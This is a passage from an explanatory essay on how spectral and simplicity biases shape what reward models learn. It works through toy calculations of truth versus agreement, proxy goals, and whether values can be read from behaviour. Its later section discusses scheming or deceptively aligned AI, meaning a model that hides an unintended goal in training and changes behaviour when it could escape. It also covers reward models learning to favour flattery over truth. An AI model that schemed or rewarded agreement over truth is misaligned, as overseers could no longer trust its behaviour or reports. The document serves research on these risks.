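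### Frequency and sums of sine waves

The frequency of a sine wave is the number of cycles it completes over a fixed interval. As z goes from 0 to 1, sin(2πkz) completes k cycles. Almost any function of one variable is a sum of such waves with different frequencies and heights. A function that changes gradually can be built mostly from low-frequency waves, but sudden jumps require high-frequency ones.

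Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 points from a sum of ten waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest and so contributed a hundred times as much to the squared error.

Rahaman and colleagues then nudged the trained weights in random directions. The fast waves deteriorated much more than the slow ones, which suggests that high-frequency functions occupy a smaller share of parameter space. Here, spectral bias is consistent with the parameter-space account of simplicity bias.

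They also added wave-shaped noise to the labels of handwritten digits. Rapidly varying noise barely affected the best accuracy reached during training, because the network learned the real pattern before the noise. Slowly varying noise reduced that accuracy more. If preference data behave similarly, stopping training early would filter out raters' random slips, but not a consistent bias, such as a liking for agreement.

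Lower-frequency functions are not always better. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured how abruptly image classifiers' outputs changed along paths between pairs of images. More accurate classifiers changed less between two images of the same class and more between images of different classes. Similarly, a good reward model would presumably need to give paraphrases of a true answer about the same score, but a much lower score when one wrong digit makes the answer false.

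### Why some patterns take longer

The standard explanation treats the network as approximately linear in its weights. Let r_i be the error on example i, meaning the network's output minus the target, and let g_i be the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δθ = −η Σ_j r_j g_j

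If the gradients stay fixed during training, this step changes the error on example i by

Δr_i = −η Σ_j K_ij r_j, where K_ij = g_i · g_j

The table of numbers K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry K_ij measures how much learning from example j changes the output on example i. Two examples with similar gradients have a large entry, so feedback on one carries over to the other.

Some patterns of error across the examples are eigenvectors of K, which means that K only multiplies them by a number, the eigenvalue λ. Any set of errors is a sum of such patterns, often called modes. Each mode shrinks on its own, and when the steps are small, the amount of mode i left after t steps is

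c_i(t) = c_i(0) × exp(−ηλ_i t)

Suppose one mode has an eigenvalue of 1 and another has 0.01. The first has 1 percent of its error left when ηt is about 4.6. At that point the second has exp(−0.046), or about 95 percent, of its error left. The second mode needs a hundred times as many steps as the first to reach 1 percent.

In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019), Cao, Fang and colleagues proved that the training of very wide networks decomposes in this way. They also showed that smoother patterns have larger eigenvalues when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Real networks have limited width, so their gradients change as they learn. According to *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022), they still follow the kernel's rates early in training, especially for modes with large eigenvalues.

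The size of the gap between eigenvalues depends on the activation function. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) explains that eigenvalues fall as a power of the frequency for ReLU networks, and exponentially for perfectly smooth activation functions. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) removed the gap almost entirely by replacing the ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. In a simplified one-layer model, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows with the fourth power of the number of ReLU units, but stays bounded with suitably scaled Hat units. When they trained networks with 8,000 units on a sum of three waves, the ReLU network learned the slow waves first, but the Hat network did not.

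### What replaces frequency for text

A sentence has no position on a line, so its score can't have a frequency in the ordinary sense. Strings of bits are an intermediate case. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral methods* that parities play the role of waves for these strings. The parity of one bit corresponds to a low frequency, and the parity of all the bits to the highest.

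Truth (T) and agreement (A) can each be coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no. The rule "true" is then T, and "agrees" is A. The rule "both" is (T + A + TA − 1)/2, which includes the two-bit parity TA. A bias towards low frequencies therefore favours "true" and "agrees" over "both" and "either", whereas a bias towards low entropy favours "both" and "either". The low-frequency bias can't separate "true" from "agrees" unless the network represents one of them more strongly.

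For text in general, the eigenfunctions of the model's kernel take the place of waves. These functions extend the kernel's eigenvectors from the training examples to all inputs. They depend on the architecture, which determines how each weight affects the output, and on the weights' values at the start of training. In a reward model, nearly all those values come from pretraining. If pretraining has produced a strong internal signal for flattery, then flattering answers on very different topics will have similar gradients, and a few judgments about some of them will change the scores of the rest.

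Which patterns a network learns first also depends on the data. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) analyses very deep networks in the linearised setting and finds that they first learn patterns along the main directions of variation in the data. In one constructed dataset, these directions correspond to a chosen frequency, and networks learn waves near that frequency before slower ones. Learning low frequencies first is therefore a special case of learning patterns with large eigenvalues first.

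### What researchers have measured in transformers

In *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024) calculated how many examples a simplified, infinitely wide transformer with one block needs to learn different functions. It needs the fewest for functions that ignore word order. The kernel's eigenvalues add up to a fixed total, and a function that depends on one particular position shares its eigenvalue with about L similar functions, where L is the number of tokens in the text. Each can therefore have at most about 1/L of the total, so the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to L. For functions that depend on pairs of positions, it grows at least in proportion to L². For a text of 1,000 tokens, these factors are a thousand and a million.

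Lavie and colleagues confirmed the predictions in small trained networks and found that word correlations in a set of Wikipedia articles are roughly independent of order. They leave open whether the results hold for large transformers. If they do, a transformer trained from scratch might learn to reward words of praise, which can appear anywhere in an answer, from fewer examples than it needs to learn to reward truth, which often depends on who did what to whom.

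Pretraining can reverse the usual spectral bias towards low frequencies. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023), researchers pretrained transformers on functions made of waves and then showed them a few points from a new function. A transformer pretrained mostly on high frequencies guessed high-frequency functions from short prompts. This is good evidence that the bias came from the pretraining data. However, the model converged more slowly than one trained mostly on low frequencies, so the architecture may still have made high frequencies harder to learn. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) proves that pretrained transformers' internal representations drift towards low-frequency patterns as the context gets longer. The proof assumes a certain form of attention and doesn't explain how training would produce that form.

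Design choices also contribute. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that forecast series of numbers. A model that read the numbers in groups of 16 largely missed the fast component of a signal, while a version that read them one at a time captured it. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, in which slow changes usually dominate.

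### Fine-tuning and the missing evidence on reward models

The most relevant language experiments are in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022). They calculated the kernel of RoBERTa-base, a pretrained transformer, and used it to solve 14 classification tasks without changing the network's features. The kernel did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks, given the same 16 or 64 examples per class. On 8 of those 12, fine-tuning behaved much as the linearised theory assumes.

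With 64 examples per class, the kernel classified the sentiment of film reviews with 89.2 percent accuracy, compared with 89.7 percent for fine-tuning. When sorting questions by type, it reached only 77.8 percent, compared with 93.2 percent for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues attribute such failures to poor prompts, and the prompt for sorting questions was a single colon. A good prompt turns the task into filling in a blank, which the model already learned to do in pretraining, so fine-tuning needs to change the weights only slightly.

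The linearised theory may describe reward models less well than prompted classifiers, because reward models usually get a new scoring layer instead of filling in a blank. Malladi and colleagues' theorem excludes models with a randomly initialised output layer. In their experiments, replacing the prompt with a separate output layer widened the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning from 3 percentage points to as many as 16 on some tasks.

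No published study seems to have measured the eigenvalues or eigenfunctions of a language reward model's kernel. In the closest work, *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (2022) applies the same theory to networks that estimate an agent's future rewards. These networks learn from rewards in simulated environments, not from human comparisons of text. It is therefore unknown whether truth or agreement has the larger eigenvalue in any reward model that developers use.

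### A feature twice as strong

A small linear model shows why the answer would matter. Let T, A and L be +1 or −1 for truth, agreement and length. Suppose the model represents agreement twice as strongly as truth, so that its inputs are T, 2A and L, and its score is

score = uT + v(2A) + wL

The target is +1 for approved answers and −1 for rejected ones. Truth and agreement coincide in the feedback, so the model fits the feedback perfectly whenever u + 2v = 1 and w = 0. The rule "true" corresponds to u = 1 and v = 0, and the rule "agrees" corresponds to u = 0 and v = 1/2.

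Gradient descent chooses between the solutions. Each update is proportional to the inputs, so v grows twice as fast as u. Starting from zero, training ends at u = 1/5 and v = 2/5. This is the minimum-norm fit, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights: 1/5, compared with 1 for "true" and 1/4 for "agrees". The learned score is

score = (1/5)T + (4/5)A

A true answer that disagrees with the rater scores 1/5 − 4/5 = −0.6, and a false answer that agrees scores +0.6. Doubling a feature's strength quadruples its influence, because its weight grows twice as fast and each unit of weight has twice the effect. Stopping early doesn't help, since the split between truth and agreement is 1 to 4 throughout training. Preference comparisons produce the same split if length is balanced across them, because approved and rejected answers differ twice as much in the agreement input as in the truth input.

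The same feedback leads to different values if the strengths, starting weights or optimiser change:

| Model | Influence of truth | Influence of agreement | Score of a true, unwelcome answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strengths | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agreement twice as strong | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| The same, but truth starts at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| The same as the second row, with sign-based updates | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

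In the third row, the model gives truth an influence of 0.5 before the feedback begins, so training supplies only the other half, which it again splits 1 to 4. An inherited preference for truth can therefore outweigh a weaker representation of it. The fourth row uses updates that depend only on each gradient's sign. Malladi and colleagues use such updates to approximate the early stages of Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers.

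A few decisive judgments change what the model eventually learns, but slowly. Suppose truth and agreement differ in 1 percent of the feedback, the rater always approves the true answer, and agreement is again twice as strong. The mode that separates the two features has an eigenvalue about 156 times smaller than that of the mode they share. When the shared mode has 1 percent of its error left, the separating mode still has 97 percent, and a true, unwelcome answer scores about −0.55. That score rises above zero only after about 16 times as much training. A developer who stopped when the average error looked small would get a model that mostly rewards agreement, even though the feedback included the judgments needed to prevent it.

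The strengths in this example are invented, but they could be measured. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, suggested that systems that have already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation might need much less feedback to learn what people intend. In this example, having learned those concepts will help only if the intended one is strong compared with the others that fit the feedback.

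### Scores far from the data

Training an assistant against a reward model pushes it towards high-scoring answers, including kinds the raters never saw. In the example with strengths of 1 and 2, suppose the assistant writes a false answer whose agreement feature is 3, although the raters saw only values of −1 and 1. That answer scores −1/5 + 3 × 4/5 = 2.2, while the best answers in the feedback scored 1.

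Networks with ReLU units can behave the same way because they are made of linear pieces. Along any straight line through the inputs, the output eventually has a constant slope. Suppose raters saw answers of 100 to 300 words, and the score rose by 1 point per 100 words. If the slope stays the same beyond 300 words, an answer of 3,000 words scores 27 points more than one of 300. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference implies that a rater would almost certainly prefer the longer answer, although no rater has judged an answer that long.

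Leike and colleagues raised this problem for reward models in 2018. They pointed out that the estimated reward would go to positive or negative infinity for extreme inputs, and that reward models might need unusual inductive biases to avoid this. They did not isolate the effect in an experiment. They showed that in one Atari game, an agent trained against a fixed reward model achieved ever higher estimated rewards while its true score collapsed, but other errors in the reward model could also have caused that.

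The problem is milder in transformers. They usually apply layer normalisation just before the final layer, so the score can't exceed a limit set by the learned weights. Text also can't vary without limit as a number can. But the limit on the score may be far above any score in the training data, and normalisation doesn't correct a slope that points the wrong way. An assistant can still score higher by making its answers more agreeable than any the raters judged.

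### Short rules that are slow to learn

Spectral bias and simplicity bias often favour the same functions, but they can differ, as with the rule "copy the previous token", which has a very short description. *Neural Redshift* (2024) describes a theory in which transformers learn the function with the shortest program in a special programming language. On that theory, a transformer should learn to copy easily.

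*Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data* (Lavie and Ringel, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion for a transformer with a fixed kernel. The copying rule's eigenvalue is tiny because the rule belongs to a large family of functions that differ only in position and vocabulary. The number of examples needed to learn the rule grows at least in proportion to text length times vocabulary size. With 8,192 positions and 65,536 possible tokens, that product is about 540 million.

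Lavie and Ringel compare this figure with earlier experiments in which language models needed about a billion tokens to form induction heads, which build on copying. The comparison is loose, because their bound counts whole sequences instead of tokens and depends on the noise level. Still, it offers an explanation for why such a simple ability appears so late.

A function can also be long to describe but quick to learn. A score that adds up 1,000 features with arbitrary weights takes thousands of bits to describe, but a network can learn it quickly because it contains no parity of more than one feature. A reward model might therefore learn a long list of mild cues, such as a confident tone or tidy formatting, before it learns a short principle that it represents poorly, such as "approve only what is true".

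### When training changes the features

The kernel calculation assumes fixed gradients, but networks usually change their features as they learn. The example becomes slightly more realistic if we replace the weights u and v with squares, u = a² and v = b², and train a and b starting from 0.01. Each now grows in proportion to its current size, so an early lead compounds. The model still fits the feedback perfectly, but truth ends up with less than 1 percent of the influence, and a true, unwelcome answer scores about −0.99 instead of −0.6.

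Feature learning could also favour truth if training on varied judgments strengthened a weak feature for it. The initial weights matter here too. Teney and colleagues cite work in which the scale of these weights influenced whether a transformer memorised its examples or learned a general rule.

A pattern's frequency may not predict how fast a network learns it, even where the kernel predicts this well. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) measured both in networks that learn to solve equations. In some designs, eigenvalues fell steadily as frequency rose, over a range of ten orders of magnitude. In others, each eigenvector mixed so many frequencies that its average frequency was no help in predicting how fast the network would learn it.

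A weaker spectral bias also has drawbacks. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shape of their activation functions, have more even eigenvalues and pick up rapid oscillations sooner. But according to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), this evenness can make training less stable, and very fine-grained versions of these networks can be more sensitive to noise. A reward model built this way might learn both rare exceptions and its raters' mistakes sooner.

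## Does a preference for simple rules favour the values people intend?

A network that prefers simple rules will tend to learn the values people intend only if those values are simpler than the alternatives that fit the feedback equally well. Many of these alternatives are proxies, meaning features or goals that match the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere. In the approval table, agreement with the rater was a proxy for truth. Some researchers expect a simpler proxy to exist in nearly every case, while others think pretraining can make the intended values just as simple.

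### Why proxies might be simpler

The pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human values are complex.
2. Some proxy usually fits the feedback just as well and is simpler.
3. Neural networks prefer simple rules.
4. Therefore, training on the feedback produces the proxy.

The claim that values are complex comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. *Complexity of value*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains the claim in terms of description length. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. These don't seem to reduce to one another. An AI that pursued only happiness might give people more freedom if that made them happier, but with enough power it would produce more happiness by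 creating vast numbers of brains set to maximum happiness.

Arbital divides the thesis into three claims: values contain many independent facts, no short principle generates those facts, and a small error in specifying them can destroy most of what people care about. Part of the case for the second claim is that only about one in 10^24 strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened to 990, because the ten bytes saved are 80 bits. This is weak evidence, because human values aren't a random string. As an example of the third claim, a specification with 950 of the necessary 1,000 bytes might achieve nothing of value if the missing part required somebody to be conscious of the good life it described.

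Factual reasoning seems to have a simple core, since preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence works in every field. Humans evolved abilities that helped them find fruit and avoid snakes, and later used the same abilities to discover general relativity. If morality has no simple core, an AI's competence could carry over to new situations while its values do not.

Frankena's list is good evidence that no one-line rule captures everything people care about, but developers may not need such a rule. Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour in training, that the goal developers specify can be much simpler than "act in accordance with human values".

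The premise about proxies is plausible when the intended goal is complicated. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of a talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, argues that gradient descent will probably find simple objectives that correlate with the intended one early in training, and then gain little by refining them. But a proxy need not be simpler than the intended goal. In the approval table, for example, "true" and "agrees" each depended on a single feature.

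### Why pretraining might make human values simple

According to the optimistic argument, values are complex, but feedback does not have to specify them from scratch. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would contain everything there is to know about their values, but an AI could not pursue those values without knowing which patterns of molecules corresponded to them. On this view, learning about values is easier than identifying which patterns correspond to them.

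Neural networks often make ordinary concepts easy to point to. Networks that learn only to predict their data often represent "tree" with a single neuron or a simple direction in their internal activity, across a range of architectures and datasets. Wentworth explains this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of whatever information about a thing matters far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to a distant observer, because noise wipes out their effects. A system with limited capacity therefore predicts best by keeping the summary and discarding the rest, and different systems should arrive at similar summaries. A concept can be a natural abstraction even if the thing it describes is complex, as a tree is.

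If human values are also a natural abstraction, a pretrained model may already represent them simply. Wentworth put the probability of this at about 70 percent for a broad class of systems that learn by prediction. If it holds, Wentworth gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that training on human feedback would lead a system to use that representation. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7 to 14 percent, in line with Wentworth's overall estimate of about 10 percent.

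One reason for the low estimate is that pretraining also supplies proxies for the intended values. To predict text, a model has to represent what people say they value, what pleases a reader and what a particular group approves of. Human feedback consists of what people say and choose, so these concepts may fit it better than the intended values do. Natural abstractions make the intended concept simple for a model to represent, but they may do the same for these proxies.

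### Measuring simplicity in the model's own concepts

The two arguments use different languages to measure simplicity. The pessimistic argument uses the number of bits needed to specify a value in ordinary code, while the optimistic one uses the number needed to pick it out from concepts the model already has. Changing the language changes any description length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. This bound is too loose to be of much use here, because a translator from ordinary code into a language model's concepts would have to include the model's billions of weights, while the difference between two candidate values might be only 20 bits.

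Carlsmith estimates how much space a model could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. But a capable model needs the concept of honesty anyway to understand what people want from it, so having honesty as a goal adds only what is needed to make the concept guide its behaviour. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to give each its own label, so pointing to a typical one should take at most about 50 bits.

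Simpler concepts might still take fewer bits to point to. Carlsmith imagines a database in which "pleasure" is entry 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, is entry 125,355. Writing these numbers in binary takes 4 bits and 17 bits, so pleasure has a 13-bit advantage. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this picture, because it requires some reason why models would store simple concepts where they are easy to look up.

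Carlsmith considers a difference of 50 bits tiny, because at one parameter per bit it would take up one twenty-billionth of the model. But if each extra bit halves a rule's starting probability, a rule that is 50 bits longer starts out about 10^15 times less likely. Whether the difference matters therefore depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions.

It is also unclear which value has the shorter description in a pretrained model. "Tell the truth" and "agree with the user" both use familiar concepts, and either could take less information to specify. Experiments on fine-tuned models have found cases where a general rule was easier to learn than a narrow one.

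### How many comparisons cancel a proxy's advantage

Suppose each extra bit in a rule's description halves its starting probability, and a proxy's description is 20 bits shorter than the intended rule's. The proxy then starts out 2^20 (about a million) times as likely as the intended rule. Only comparisons in which the two rules favour different responses can change these odds.

Suppose the rater follows the intended rule in 90 percent of such comparisons. Each correct choice multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. Each mistake divides them by 9. The average gain is

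0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 ≈ 2.5 bits

On average, about eight of these decisive comparisons therefore cancel the proxy's advantage. If only one comparison in 1,000 is decisive, the developer needs about 8,000 in total. Eight decisive comparisons may not be enough, because the intended rule is ahead only when correct choices outnumber mistakes by at least seven. With eight, this happens only if the rater makes no mistakes, which has a probability of 43 percent. With 11, the probability that the intended rule is ahead is 91 percent.

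| Rater's accuracy on decisive comparisons | Average evidence from each | Decisive comparisons needed | Total if 1 in 1,000 is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.5 bits | 3 | 3,000 |
| 90% | 2.5 bits | 8 | 8,000 |
| 70% | 0.49 bits | 41 | 41,000 |
| 60% | 0.12 bits | 171 | 171,000 |

The number of decisive comparisons needed to overcome a proxy's advantage grows much more slowly than the proxy's initial odds. A proxy 200 bits shorter than the intended rule starts out 10^60 times as likely, but 80 decisive comparisons from a 90 percent accurate rater would cancel this advantage. If one in 1,000 comparisons is decisive, Banerjee's 50,000 would include about 50 decisive ones. At 90 percent accuracy, those 50 would outweigh an advantage of about 125 bits, but at 60 percent they would outweigh only 6 bits. If most raters share a misconception, their accuracy on decisive comparisons falls below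 one half, and more data would strengthen the proxy.

These figures assume that errors are independent and that the learner follows Bayes' rule exactly. Gradient descent may respond to evidence much more slowly, as in the earlier linear example with truth and agreement.

A model can also learn the rater's errors if they are predictable. Suppose the rater makes a mistake in 10 percent of comparisons, and a third rule, "choose what the rater would choose", predicts every mistake. The intended rule leaves an average of 0.47 bits of each choice unexplained, and the third rule leaves none. Even if the third rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the intended rule, it gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 comparisons, well before the 8,000 needed for the intended rule to do better than the simple proxy. For the intended rule to still give the shorter total after 8,000 comparisons,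 the third rule would have to be about 3,750 bits longer.

The feedback has to be good enough to favour human values over crude proxies, but too noisy for the model to work out how people produced it. Wentworth warned that there may be no amount of noise that meets both conditions.

### Separating a person's values from their mistakes

The calculation assumed that everyone could tell which of the rater's choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't tell this from behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations.

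A policy π describes a person's behaviour by giving their action in every situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 for how much the person values it. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π. The observer is assumed to know π completely, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

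Every reward function fits, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Preferring simple pairs would normally rule out such contrived explanations. Take a rater who usually prefers true answers but sometimes chooses a welcome falsehood. At least five explanations fit:

| What the rater values | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Truth | Seeks it, but with a bias towards welcome answers |
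| Nothing | Makes these choices regardless of any reward |
| Making exactly these choices | Always takes the most rewarding option |
| Avoiding exactly these choices | Always takes the least rewarding option |
| Falsehood | Acts as the biased truth-seeker would if every reward changed sign |

An AI would behave very differently depending on which of these rewards it maximised. Under the third explanation it would reproduce the rater's mistakes, and under the last it would promote falsehood.

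Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the three explanations in the middle of the table are nearly as simple as any that fit. They also proved that valuing falsehood is about as simple an explanation as valuing truth, though both may be much more complex than the other three. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. They assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or changing the sign of both, add at most c bits. Start with the simplest pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π, and a short program can turn π into the planner that ignores rewards. If p_π is that planner and 0 is the reward function that values nothing, then

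K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair (p, R) that fits. Similar steps give the pairs that value making or avoiding exactly these choices. Changing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also changes the length by at most c bits. The reversed values are therefore about as simple as the original ones.

A difference of c bits could still make one explanation much more probable than another, so the theorem doesn't imply that they are equally probable. But all five explanations predict the same choice in every situation, so feedback can't change their relative probabilities.

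Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the three contrived ones in the middle of the table. The sensible explanation would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that people disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of work have not produced a simple way to read values from behaviour.

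These arguments are weaker than the proof. They show that the sensible explanation is complex, but their conclusion also requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. If brains contain something like values and a planning process, the shortest program might use them to produce the behaviour. The contrived explanations would then include that program and be slightly longer than it. Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that judging each choice as a success or a mistake takes information beyond the behaviour itself, and nobody has found a short way to derive it.

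A second objection is that the same argument would also count against preferring simple laws in physics. A physicist could put the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions and propose laws that do nothing, yet a preference for simplicity still seems to lead physicists to useful laws. However, physicists mainly need to predict what will happen, including in experiments nobody has run. The observer in the theorem can already predict everything the person would do and still not know what to help them achieve.

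People can also say what they value and admit their mistakes. But these statements are behaviour too, and treating them as sincere and well informed requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions, and a few might be enough to infer the rest from data.

Reward models already make an assumption about how raters err. The Bradley–Terry formula treats choices that depart from a rater's preferences as random noise, so a consistent bias counts as a preference. Pretraining might supply a better assumption, since people write a great deal about their mistakes, but training still has to make the model rely on what they wrote.

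Later work has mostly studied which assumptions help to infer preferences from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how far behaviour determines a reward function, and finds that adding assumptions about the learner's inductive bias leaves its analysis largely unchanged. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices reveal neither preferences nor beliefs without further restrictions, but that knowing one can help to identify the other. For instance, if a player gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing, their choices can reveal how likely they think each move is to succeed.

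People may also still be learning what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that when a learner's average regret disappears over time, its choices in general reveal only its favourite action in each situation. An observer can recover more if the learner is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that its probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of the option's value, but that requires the learner to know exactly how good each option is. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) finds that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another where the rewards have a different scale. It proposes changing the environment to tell them apart. This can work when the observer knows what form the bias takes, but Armstrong and Mindermann allow any bias.

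### Do most simple goals lead to deception?

A more serious worry is that a trained model will have an unintended goal and hide it, behaving well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Researchers call such a model a schemer, or deceptively aligned. Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a preference for simple rules favours schemers.

Hubinger treats a capable model as having three parts: knowledge of the world, a method for achieving goals, and a goal. If all successful models need much the same knowledge and methods, they differ mainly in how complex their goals are. A model that shares the developers' goal has to specify it in full, and one that defers to the developers has to specify exactly whom or what to defer to. A schemer can have any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, because it can use its knowledge of the world to work out how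 to please the developers. The more complex the intended goal, the more a preference for simple rules favours the schemer.

A preference for fast computation would favour honest models, since a schemer has to work out each time why it should cooperate. Hubinger doubts this preference is strong enough, because larger models generally do better by spending more computation on simpler algorithms. The size of the schemer's advantage in simplicity is also unclear. Hubinger thinks an advantage of 10 bits (odds of about 1,000 to 1) might be manageable, but 10,000 bits (about 10^3010 to 1) would be much worse. Ordinary feedback can't cancel even the smaller advantage, because a successful schemer gives the approved response in every comparison.

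Carlsmith thinks schemers' simplicity advantage is probably small. Every capable model already represents the developers' goal, so a schemer saves only the parameters needed to point to it, and its extra reasoning may itself need parameters. A strong preference for simple goals would also have the odd result that, if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins would end up with that goal instead. Carlsmith still takes scheming seriously, mainly because of a counting argument: many different goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while only fairly specific ones would make it behave well without scheming.

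Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,100,828 functions assign answers to problems. Nearly all the functions that fit the examples are wrong about most other problems, but the network still generalised. Researchers can find networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else if they train for failure, but ordinary training avoids them.

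The experiment refutes any argument that counts all functions equally. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, defends a version that gives simpler goals more weight. Suppose the part of a model that specifies its goal has room for L bits, and one goal needs only k of them. The other L − k bits can take any value, so this goal has a share of

2^(L − k) / 2^L = 2^(−k)

of all possible settings. Counting settings therefore gives the same answer as favouring short descriptions. It also allows many slightly complex goals to outweigh a simpler one. If the intended goal takes 15 bits and 1,000 unintended goals take 20 bits each, the intended goal is 32 times as likely as any one of the others, but together they are about 31 times as likely as the intended goal.

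This version doesn't predict that networks will fail at addition. An arbitrary function has to match the answers to the 992 examples by luck, which takes about 14.3 bits per example, or roughly 14,000 bits in all. Addition matches them automatically and takes far fewer bits to describe. The feedback therefore eliminates nearly all the arbitrary functions, but it eliminates no schemers, because any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to produce the right answers. This difference is the best reply to Belrose and Pope's comparison. However, the reply assumes that the model already has long-term goals and knows enough about training to deceive, and Byrnes doubts that this describes current language models well.

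Belrose and Pope question whether networks have a separate part for goals. They think an AI learns many habits that depend on context, and that "goal" is a label people apply to the resulting behaviour, in which case there would be no set of goals to count. They also argue that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when subtle cues suggest it could escape.

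That last argument conflicts with Hubinger's because the two use different measures of simplicity. Scheming may be like parity, which has a short description but high sensitivity and is hard for small transformers to learn. But a rule's sensitivity depends on which inputs the network works with. If a pretrained model already has a clear internal signal for whether it is in training, a rule that uses this signal may be no harder to learn than the "first bit" rule.

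The dispute continued after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, the book's website says an AI might want something other than what developers trained it to want "because there are many ways to perform well in training." A critical response, *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could refute.

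*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are chosen at random on the circle, 1/2 if its midpoint is chosen at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random anywhere inside the circle. Similarly, the share of AI systems with dangerous goals depends on whether one counts goals, programs or network weights.

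One commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of counting that didn't deliberately favour them. The post's author answered with an analogy to evolution. Only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs readily. The analogy doesn't show that training favours good values as strongly as evolution favoured legs. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but gives it less weight the further the counted possibilities are from how developers train AI.

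## How much preference data it takes to change a reward model's values

In the earlier calculation, about eight decisive comparisons cancelled a proxy's 20-bit head start. Researchers can't read a base model's head start from its weights, but they can train reward models from different base models on the same comparisons and measure how long the difference between them lasts. The most direct such study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), compares reward models built on Meta's Llama language models with others built on Google's Gemma.

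### "Freedom" and "love"

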